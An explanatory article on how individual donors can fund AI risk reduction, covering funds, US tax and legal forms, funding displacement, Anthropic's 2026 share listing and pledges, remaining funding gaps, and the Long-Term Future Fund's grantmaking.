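# How individuals can help reduce AI risk: donating to research, advocacy and re-granting funds

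## What one person can give, and how gifts are judged

Private donors fund much of the work outside AI companies to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some pay for alignment research, technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others support groups that press governments for rules or for a halt to AI development, or candidates who promise to regulate the industry. A few very rich funders supply most of the money, but almost anyone can give to the same recipients.

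These donors most fear existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual account, companies build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended or serve people who mean harm, and by then no one can stop them. Many people dispute this. Some AI researchers think the danger is small or remote, and some critics would first deal with the harms AI already does. Many charitable donors prefer to fund malaria nets, whose results they can count. Even people who are convinced of the danger can hesitate to give. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one donor admits to worrying about existential risk for years without ever giving directly to reduce it, partly because they disliked the cause "on an emotional level".

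### The options

The options differ less in price than in how much judgement they ask of the giver. The minimums and times below are rough.

| Option | Minimum cost | Time needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund | A few dollars | Under an hour | The fund's evaluators |
| A named organisation | A few dollars | Hours to days of reading | The donor |
| An individual researcher | A few dollars towards a shared project; far more to pay a salary | Days, including talks with the researcher | The donor |
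| A candidate | A few dollars | An hour or more | The donor |
| One's own time (letters, calls, volunteering) | Nothing | From ten minutes | The volunteer |
| A change of career | Lost pay, sometimes retraining | Months to years | The person, and whoever hires them |

The *Donation guide* (2025) bases its advice for people with $1 to $1,000 to give on how much time they have. Someone with less than an hour should give to a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where professional evaluators assess applicants. Donors call this re-granting because the fund picks the final recipients. With up to 50 hours, a donor might instead choose a project, follow a knowledgeable friend, browse the funding website Manifund, or enter a donor lottery for the chance to direct a larger pot. People who make giving a lasting commitment should consider these other options first and use a fund as the fallback.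 The reasoning is that large grantmakers have little time for each dollar they hand out, so a patient small donor can find opportunities they miss.

*A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, a 2024 post by a staff member of the large US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), compares giving through a fund with giving directly. Giving through a fund is quick, usually brings better tax treatment and can be done on a regular schedule. A direct gift can reach the recipient sooner, and it can go to political groups that some funds may not support or to recipients who would rather not be associated with a particular fund. People who work in AI safety hear about funding opportunities early and can judge them better than most. They also tend to know the applicants socially, and commenters on the post recommended judging gifts to friends less favorably.

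### Legal forms in the United States

A US donor's recipient usually has one of four legal forms.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Gift deductible? | Donor's name public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | None | Yes | No, except at private foundations |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofit | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Generally no | No |
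| Super PAC | Allowed but taxable | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | No | Yes, above $200 a year |
| Candidate committee | Allowed but taxable | Runs the candidate's campaign | No | Yes, above $200 per election cycle |

Most research groups and funds are 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for the US Congress. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to contact them. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count, so a charity can publish a study of AI regulation without using up its lobbying allowance. By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's work, and most charities stay under this vague standard. They can instead choose a numerical limit of 20% of the first $500,000 of annual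 spending, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could then spend $250,000 of it on lobbying tax-free, including at most $62,500 on appeals to the general public.

Since the start of 2026, even taxpayers who do not itemise their deductions may be able to deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts to charities, according to the IRS's *Tips for tracking charitable donations* (2026). Gifts to individuals do not qualify, so a donor who wants a deduction for funding a researcher usually has to give through a charity that controls the grant.

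A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, which is why groups that exist to change the law often choose this form. Gifts to one are generally not tax-deductible, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Some movements run both a charity and a sister 501(c)(4). Neither form has to make ordinary donors' names public. Charities must give the tax authorities the names of substantial donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in a year, but a public charity can black out the names in its public filings. A 501(c)(4) reports the amounts without the names, as Chung notes.

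Election donations follow different rules. An individual could give a candidate committee, the candidate's own campaign account, up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to *Understanding ways to support federal candidates* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Unpaid volunteering does not count towards the limit. A super PAC may take unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, as Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains. Gifts to either are not tax-deductible, as a table in the University of Texas at Austin's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities* shows. Political committees also report each larger donor's name, address, employer and occupation to the FEC, and a donor who later wants a government job may regret that record.

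Donors can avoid disclosure by giving through a 501(c)(4). If the group then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the group as its donor. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, treats this as a serious abuse. The Congressional Research Service is more neutral in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, but agrees that the original source of the money may stay hidden.

Donors outside the US face different rules. Under the UK's Gift Aid scheme, a charity can claim 25p from the government for every £1 that a UK taxpayer gives, and higher-rate taxpayers can claim further relief themselves. Gifts made directly to an American nonprofit normally don't qualify for either, so British donors look for a UK charity that does the work or passes the money on. In Germany, the donation platform Effektiv Spenden has set up an AI safety fund. US law bars foreign nationals from giving to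 American candidates, PACs and super PACs.

### What a $1,000 gift changes

Suppose a research group needs $500,000 for next year. It has raised $400,000, and a donor is thinking of adding $1,000.

In the first version of the story, a large funder has already decided to pay whatever is missing in December. The funder pays $100,000 without the gift and $99,000 with it, so the group ends up with $500,000 either way. This is funding displacement, which donors call "funging", from "fungible". A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This gift has no counterfactual impact on the group's budget, but it leaves the large funder with an extra $1,000, and the gift's effect is whatever the funder does with that money.

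Without the large funder, the group finishes the year with $1,000 more than it otherwise would have. What matters is the marginal value of that money, meaning the good done by the next dollar rather than the average one. If the $400,000 pays for four researchers and a fifth would cost the remaining $100,000, then $1,000 alone hires nobody. But if the total of other late gifts is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, there is about a 1% chance that this gift lets the group hire the fifth researcher. On average, it pays for a hundredth of a researcher, plus whatever use the group finds for the money in the years when it falls short.

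The missing $100,000 is the group's room for more funding, meaning how much more it could use well. A target like this is less exact than it looks, since the 500,001st dollar would usually still do some good. *Room for more funding*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), says that the cut-off is a matter of definition. Critics of the idea prefer to plot a curve of impact against budget instead of describing a gap.

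Most real gifts fall somewhere between the two versions. Let *d* be the share of the gift that displaces other money, *g* the good that an extra dollar does at the group, and *f* the good that an extra dollar does in the large funder's hands. Each dollar given then does this much good:

(1 − *d*) × *g* + *d* × *f*

If half of a gift replaces money a large funder would have given, and the funder spends that money on a grant 80% as good, the gift keeps 90% of its apparent value. Displacement is therefore a modest problem for donors who trust the funder's judgement, but a serious one for donors who think the funder will leave the money unspent, or who give because they disagree with the funder.

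GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, makes a similar subtraction. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 to bring about a programme that saves 1,000 lives. The programme also draws in $5,000 of government money that would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell therefore credits the charity with saving 750 lives, at a cost of $6.66 per life.

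The calculation is easy for anyone who knows *d*, but usually nobody does. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), a write-up of a grant for research into why other funders pass over the projects GiveWell supports, calls displacement a major uncertainty in GiveWell's analyses of its top charities, even though GiveWell has studied those charities, which provide things like bednets and vitamin A, for years. A person with $1,000 for a young AI group can do little more than ask who else might pay, and when. Donors can also take this reasoning too far, because two who each wait for the other can leave the group with neither gift. Displacement should be smallest where a large funder cannot or will not step in. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* counts urgent projects and election campaigns with legal caps on gifts among these cases.

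### One cause or several

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that a small donor who wants to do the most good should give everything to one cause, not split it between cancer research and famine relief, say, as many people do. If cancer research is the best use of the first $100, it is almost certainly the best use of the second, because $100 does not noticeably shrink the problem of cancer. Suppose a dollar does *a* units of good at one cause and *b* at another, and the gift is too small to change either number. A donor who gives *x* dollars of $1,000 to the first cause and the rest to the second does *ax* + *b*(1,000 − *x*) units of good. This is a straight line in *x*, so it is highest at one end, where all $1,000 goes to a single cause.

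Uncertainty about *a* and *b* does not by itself justify splitting a gift. Suppose each $500 does either one unit of good or two, and the chance of two is 60% at cause A and 50% at cause B. Giving the whole $1,000 to A does 3.2 units of good on average, giving it all to B does 3.0, and splitting it does 3.1. Splitting is safer, though. If the two causes succeed or fail independently, the chance of the worst result, two units in total, is 20% with a split and 40% if everything goes to A.

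Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, thinks that safety is not worth a tenth of a unit. In his view, people may be as cautious as they like with their own welfare, but someone who chooses for others should maximise those people's expected welfare. He is answering, among others, the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work on decision theory allows a rational person to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

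In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) question what the cautious donor is being cautious about. Splitting makes it more certain that *my* gift did something, but not necessarily that the world goes well, which depends on far more than my gift. They show that caution about one's own difference can lead a donor to choose an option that is worse by a very weak standard, because it offers no better chance of reaching any given level of good and a lower chance of reaching some. This caution can also lead a whole group of donors to do less good overall. Suppose a thousand people can each either do one unit of good for sure or take an independent 50% chance of doing three and otherwise none. If everyone plays safe, the total is 1,000, whereas if everyone gambles, it will almost certainly be near 1,500. Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling the cautious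 preference wrong, since people may have reasons besides benevolence, such as wanting a meaningful life. But their argument looks strong as an account of what benevolence requires.

Spreading donations across several groups makes more sense where Landsburg's assumption fails. Tomasik (2013) accepts concentrating gifts on large charities that can absorb a lot of money, but recommends spreading them among small start-ups, where returns fall off quickly and a funder learns something from each project. Many AI safety groups are small, but $1,000 is rarely more than one of them can use, so this advice applies mostly to donors who could fill a project's whole budget. Donors of any size have some reason to spread gifts among advocacy groups, because these groups can cite their number of supporters to politicians, and a $20 donor adds as much to that count as a $2,000 one.

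*Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* raises a more practical worry. If donors give everything to the cause they rank first, a tiny change in their noisy estimates can redirect all their future donations. That is true, but when two causes are nearly level, a donor loses little by choosing either one or splitting between them. The argument therefore shows only that splitting is harmless in close cases, not that it is better.

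*A case for donating to AI risk reduction* argues that spreading money across causes makes sense for a whole movement or a very large grantmaker, but that individuals do better to specialise, much as few people would hold several part-time jobs in unrelated fields. A field can still fund a variety of work if each person in it backs a single thing. Some people also give to keep up their morale, or to show friends that they care about suffering today. The post suggests that they work out how large a gift would satisfy that wish and put the rest into AI risk.

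## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing and the gaps large donors leave

The effect of a small gift depends on what large funders would do without it. In late 2026, some of those funders are about to have far more to give. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November. Its founders and about half of its staff have promised to give stock away, and many have ties to effective altruism, which counts AI risk among its main causes. A person with $1,000 to donate could reasonably wonder whether the field still needs it.

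### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. It was the largest listing so far, raising $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to $88.30 by the close the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

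Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A month earlier, it was valued at about two-thirds of that, based on the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge is not legally binding, and Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not yet decided the timing, amounts or recipients, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026).

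Anthropic adds its own shares to those its staff donate, which gives them a stronger incentive to follow through. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early hires could get three matching shares for each one they gave. The programme cost the company $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026), a close reading of the company's documents.

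Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a third source of money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, worth roughly $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price stays above a new milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price, and each later one is 50% above the last. To meet the first, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together commit about a fifth of its shares to the public good.

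AI safety groups outside Anthropic have little reason to count on the fund, though. Anthropic says the fund might pay for work on, for example, how AI affects workers, and it keeps its own safety research inside the company. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, whose board decides for now who gets the money. Unlike a private foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that with this structure "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in the October announcement, but Token Runner points out that the stock market filing does not repeat that promise.

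Most of the staff money will take months to arrive. Current and former employees, along with consultants and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Most of the rest are covered by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. It releases about 303 million shares on both 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on both 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and more will be released through the next year. Investors own many of these shares, so the schedule gives only a rough idea of when charities might benefit. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

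Even then, some of them will put the money into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose the recipients later. The money can stay there for years.

### A forecast of $37 billion a year

Most guesses about the total go back to *The third wave of American philanthropy* by Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She expects AI fortunes to drive a third wave of giving, after those driven by industrial and then internet fortunes. She started her estimate with wealth already set aside for charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of that company, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026. To this she added what Anthropic's founders and staff had promised to give. She estimated that these donors would add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, and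 perhaps $100 billion.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* reduces the forecast to two inputs, about $400 billion of assets and a spending rate of about 10% a year, which gives $40 billion a year. It argues that the rate is defensible but that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. If both companies lost half their value and donors spent 5% a year, the legal minimum for a private foundation, the total would be $10 billion a year. If the companies doubled in value and donors kept to 10%, it would be $80 billion. Both cases are plausible, since the OpenAI stake was worth only about $130 billion in autumn 2025.

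Others doubt that the donors will follow through. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from Geneva Global, which advises donors, describes similar excitement over the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that this wave will change less than people think. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. The forecast is a reasonable estimate of how much these people could give, but it is much less reliable as a prediction of how much they will give in any particular year.

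It also covers every cause. Charities working on extreme poverty, vaccines and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety.

### Who pays for AI safety now

AI safety funding has grown quickly even without the Anthropic money. The table shows only grants for AI safety, in millions of dollars. Every 2026 figure is a forecast. "Est." marks a figure an outside observer estimated from partial data, and "plan" marks one based on the funder's stated intentions.

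| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | 400 (public grants only) | 1,000 (est.) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | 60 | 350 (est.) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 (est.) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 (plan) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 (plan: 20–40) |
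| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 (est.) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 (est.) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 10 (est.) | Unknown |
| Manifund | Donors on an open website | 6 | 6 (est.) |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organisation | 0 | 4 (plan) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Many donors, large and small | 3 (est.) | Closed during the year |

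The columns add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, roughly a threefold rise. Both totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give through others. The Longview forecast doubles what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at AI safety's share of a $1 billion budget for all causes. Still, the errors would have to be very large for funding to stay flat in 2026.

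Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of the 2025 total. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56% in 2026, but one organisation will still decide where more than half of the money goes.

### What happens to the value of $1,000

As a field gets more money, its best projects get funded first, so each extra dollar does less good. Economists often approximate this with a logarithm. Suppose yearly spending *S* does *k* ln *S* of good, where *k* is a constant. The marginal value of a dollar is then *k*/*S*. If spending quadruples from $500 million to $2 billion, an extra $1,000 does a quarter as much good as before. By the same formula, the increase in the table would cut the value of a gift to a little under a third of its 2025 level.

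This assumes that the supply of good projects stays the same. Suppose instead that *N* equally good projects split total spending *S* equally, and that the good each does grows with the logarithm of its funding. The marginal value of a dollar is then proportional to *N*/*S*. If spending quadruples and the number of projects doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good as before. If the number of projects also quadruples, an extra dollar does as much good as before. New money may therefore reduce small donors' impact less than it first seems, provided that capable people start organisations as fast as funding grows.

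They may not manage that. Ransohoff is unsure whether there are $50 billion worth of projects that would appeal to the new donors, and she expects the money to go unspent if there are not. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* replies that an extra $50 billion would not be hard to spend, since American giving grew by $30 billion in the past year alone. A small gift keeps its value if the large donors hold their money back, because *S* stays low. But if they spend it on whatever is available, *S* rises while *N* does not, and the average gift loses value fast.

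The logarithm is only a convenient assumption, and averages obscure differences between kinds of work. A funder that triples its budget may not spend any more on the kinds it has always avoided.

### The gaps

Benjamin Todd, who had just helped evaluate applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described such gaps in January 2025. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which Coefficient Giving advises. Groups that Good Ventures would not support could reach only about a quarter of the available money, by Todd's guess, and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get a grant. He expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and nearly two years later they have covered some of them.

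| Gap in January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical research and fellowships | Largely closed. Coefficient gave the research fellowship MATS nearly $40 million in 2025, and the research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million |
| New groups needing under $250,000, individuals, urgent requests | Partly closed. BlueDot Impact now makes fast grants and Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, but the Long-Term Future Fund has shut |
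| Think tanks outside the US | Partly closed. Coefficient made grants of over $1 million to British groups, but some think tanks want to avoid American money altogether |
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Probably open. Donors still describe Coefficient as wary of politically charged work |
| Work that Good Ventures rated too low, such as much of the theory of how goal-directed agents reason | Unclear. A bigger budget can lower the bar, but a funder who doubts the work can still refuse |
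| Election campaigns | Open. Foundations still cannot contribute |

Large funders tend to miss small projects because each of their staff has so much money to place. Coefficient's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million each in 2025, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. Coefficient has around 70 people working on AI safety, so with a budget of $1 billion, each would have to place about $14 million a year. That would give them good reason to pass over even an excellent researcher who needs $20,000. A friend or former colleague of the researcher can pay within a week, an advantage that donors without such contacts don't have.

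Company money has not filled the election gap either. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, but barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed. Political committees funded by the AI industry had no such limit. Many people had assumed Anthropic's gift would pay for advertisements in the midterm elections.

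Money can speed up a group's work more easily than it can keep the group independent. A group that assesses AI companies, or campaigns to restrict them, loses credibility if those companies or their shareholders pay its salaries. It may also soften its criticism without being asked. When Anthropic announced the gift to Public First Action, it argued that the policies it was backing would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, which may well be true. Those policies included transparency rules, export controls on chips and targeted regulation of the nearest-term dangers, but not a halt to AI development, which some advocacy groups want. Even when a company sincerely supports regulation, its donations can determine which kinds of regulation have well-funded advocates.

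Few of the large funders are financially independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard notes that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it. That removes the personal motive, but the nonprofit can give away more when Anthropic does well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. These ties don't show that any funder has gone easy on AI companies, and both Tallinn and Coefficient have supported critics of the industry. But a fall in AI shares would hurt many of the field's budgets at once. A thousand people who each give $200 a year provide a group with $200,000 a year that doesn't depend on those shares, and money like this is probably worth more to a watchdog than to a research laboratory.

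### Charities or lobbying groups

Some donors argued in 2026 that gifts should move from 501(c)(3) charities to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, which they consider neglected. The AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they call the largest AI safety 501(c)(4), spent $310,000. Most foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes cannot give much to a 501(c)(4), and funders who legally can often fear for their reputation, which leaves individuals to fund these groups. They also argue that companies can ignore safety research until a law requires them to use it. They cite the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to countries such as China. The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

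The budget comparison shows that AI safety lobbying was small, but not that more of it would work. The industry's total covers every kind of AI issue, and a newcomer with $1 million might achieve little against established lobbyists. The figures are also out of date, since Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was about 65 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Proponents also counted only three policy grants among the 158 they found for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, but they searched for the word "policy" and missed large grants to several policy institutes. Those institutes also seem to be charities, so the narrower claim about 501(c)(4)s still holds.

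Tax is the obvious objection to the switch. Proponents answer it by comparing gifts that cost the donor the same amount. Take someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity under the 2026 federal rules:

- The first 0.5% of income given away earns no deduction, so $25,000 drops out and $975,000 remains.
- The deduction saves at most 35 cents on the dollar, or $341,250.
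- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The donor could give that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) instead and be no worse off. Doing so does more good if each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) does at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

The tax argument against giving to 501(c)(4)s is weaker for most small donors than for the rich. A single person who earns $80,000 in 2026 has $63,900 of taxable income after the standard deduction of $16,100, and pays the 22% rate on income above $50,400. Like most Americans, this person does not itemise deductions, so the new allowance for cash gifts to charity covers up to $1,000. Giving $1,000 to a charity saves $220 in tax and so costs $780, which means a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) has to do 1.28 times as much good to match it. Gifts beyond the first $1,000 are not deductible, so the two kinds of gift then cost the same. If the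 person does itemise, the 0.5% floor removes the first $400, and a $1,000 gift saves only $132. State taxes can change these figures a little.

The financial case for giving to charities rather than 501(c)(4)s is strongest for some of the people with the most to give. An early Anthropic employee with a three-to-one match can turn $1 million of stock into $4 million for a charity. Even if the gift costs the employee $658,750 after the tax deduction, and leaving aside capital gains tax, which complicates gifts of shares, a dollar at an unmatched 501(c)(4) would have to do about six times as much good as a dollar at the charity. Most such employees should probably use the match. This also suggests that the new Anthropic money will go mainly to charities, which strengthens the case for other donors to fund groups that aren't charities.

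Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about AI safety giving, replied that whether a group does research or advocacy matters more than its legal form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade and PauseAI US are all charities that do advocacy. Large funders mostly avoid that work too, with exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dickens considers all three groups short of money, except perhaps MIRI. He agrees that a 501(c)(4) has fewer possible funders but doubts that this explains much of the shortage. He is also unsure that lobbying is better than other advocacy, partly because lobbyists work out of sight and outsiders can't easily tell who is good at it. The post's author accepted that research versus advocacy was the more important distinction but defended legal form as a useful guide to who else might fund a group.

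Given Dickens's point, a donor who thinks advocacy is underfunded can give to a charity that does it and keep both the deduction and any match. The 501(c)(4) then has to outperform that charity, rather than a well-funded research group, by the required margin. It might still do so if a bill is close to a vote and the charity has used up its lobbying allowance.

### Now, later or elsewhere

Todd expected other donors to fill the gaps, which was also a reason to give early. One reader who held OpenAI stock responded by selling $200,000 more of it than planned. Donors face the same choice at the end of 2026, while most of Anthropic employees' shares are still locked up.

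The earlier model gives a rough way to compare giving now with waiting a year. A donor who waits earns a return on the money, and each dollar does more good if good projects have multiplied and less if total spending has grown. If the return is 7%, the number of projects grows by half and spending triples again, a saved dollar does 1.07 × 1.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.54 times as much good as a dollar given now. If AI shares crash, spending halves and the number of projects stays the same, a saved dollar does 1.07 ÷ 0.5, or 2.14 times as much. If these are the only two outcomes, waiting does more good on average when the chance of a crash is above about 29%.

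Few people would put the chance of such a fall within a single year that high, so the model supports giving most of the money now. It also supports keeping a modest reserve, since a group that loses its main funder in a bad year may close for good. The reserve should not be in AI shares, which would lose value in the same year the donor needed the money. For elections and bills, the deadline determines when to give.

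Donors could also respond to the new money by leaving AI safety to the rich and supporting another cause. Whether that makes sense depends on how much more good they thought a dollar did in AI safety before the new money arrived. If the value of that dollar falls to a quarter, a donor who thought it did ten times as much good as a dollar for global health should still prefer AI safety, because it would still do 2.5 times as much, but a donor who thought it did twice as much should switch, because it would now do half as much.

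The new donors will also give to other causes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, and the director of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. But the marginal value of donations falls less when new money goes to a larger cause. On the logarithmic curve, an extra $5 billion lowers it by 9% in a $50 billion field, while the growth in the table lowers it by about 69% in AI safety. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a Center for Global Development series on global poverty and health, includes an argument that donors could spend an extra $50 billion a year effectively.

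This is a serious argument for switching if a donor would otherwise give to a large research group. It is a much weaker argument against giving to a candidate, a small project the donor knows well, or a watchdog that refuses AI company money, because most of the new funding will never reach them.

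## The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

The usual advice for donors with less than an hour to spare is to give to a fund. From 2017 to the summer of 2026, that often meant the Long-Term Future Fund, which took gifts of any size and made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran it alongside funds for other causes. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, or about $42,000 each. It also covered pandemics and nuclear war, but in its last years it focused mostly on AI risk. Its managers closed it in August 2026, when the field was expecting far more money.

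### From a few large grants to hundreds of small ones

In its first two rounds, the fund gave mostly to established organisations and published little explanation of its choices, as Sempere recounts in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). A new team then took over, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. They backed individuals and untested ideas and explained their choices at length. Some readers fiercely criticised those choices. The team's budget was hard to predict. In the round covered by EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led them to reopen applications for two weeks, and they made 21 grants worth $875,150.

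Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with a form that stayed open year-round. Few other funders would consider any kind of request at any time, and applications quadrupled. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a major funder of AI safety shut down as a result, which sent still more applicants to the fund.

| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Share approved | Value |
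|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $6.3 million |

The first two rows come from Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) and the third from a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024).

### How an application became a grant

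1. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, as the fund called its evaluators.
2. That manager weighed the likely benefits, the risks and the cost, often after questioning the applicant and checking references, and gave a score from −5 to +5.
3. Other managers could add their own scores. By mid-2023 they often didn't, and the chair provided the only second opinion on most applications.
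4. The application passed if its average score beat the funding threshold.
5. The chair and outside advisers reviewed the decision, and a legal check followed before any money moved.

The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

Averaging the managers' scores lets one enthusiastic manager get a project funded. With a threshold of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 pass, while three scores of 2.8 fail. The managers intended this, because they thought a project that everyone mildly liked was less likely to become a big success, and they leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral. For example, they gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintained about 15 websites and other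 projects for people new to AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it doubted that it met the bar, partly because they feared that mediocre websites would put newcomers off the field. The grant passed when the managers voted.

Nearly all of these managers had other jobs in the field, and most gave the fund three to ten hours a week. The fund chose this arrangement so that grants for alignment research, for example, would depend on the judgement of people who did alignment research. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), the fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch) argued that a funder without such people lets mediocre scientists or non-scientists set the research agenda. The arrangement also needed few staff. Habryka guessed that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent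 of 1.5 full-time staff, while one team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. By that estimate, the fund made about three times as many grants per person, although Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger.

But managers with only a few spare hours took shortcuts. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, wrote that managers relied heavily on their own networks, so applicants they had already heard of were much more likely to get money. Managers also found it hard to assess new organisations with large budgets, which take longer to investigate than a single researcher. Bergal thought the work had become lonelier, and that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She was also never convinced that people doing good research should spend their time on grants, which made it harder for her to recruit them.

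### What the next $1,000 bought

In August 2023 the fund described the grants that extra donations would pay for, which was more useful than advertising its best work, as most charities do. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each band, and Zhang combined them into fictional examples.

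| Raised over six months | Threshold | Example of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | $55,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
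| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had led to little, to try another kind of research |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think mattered much |

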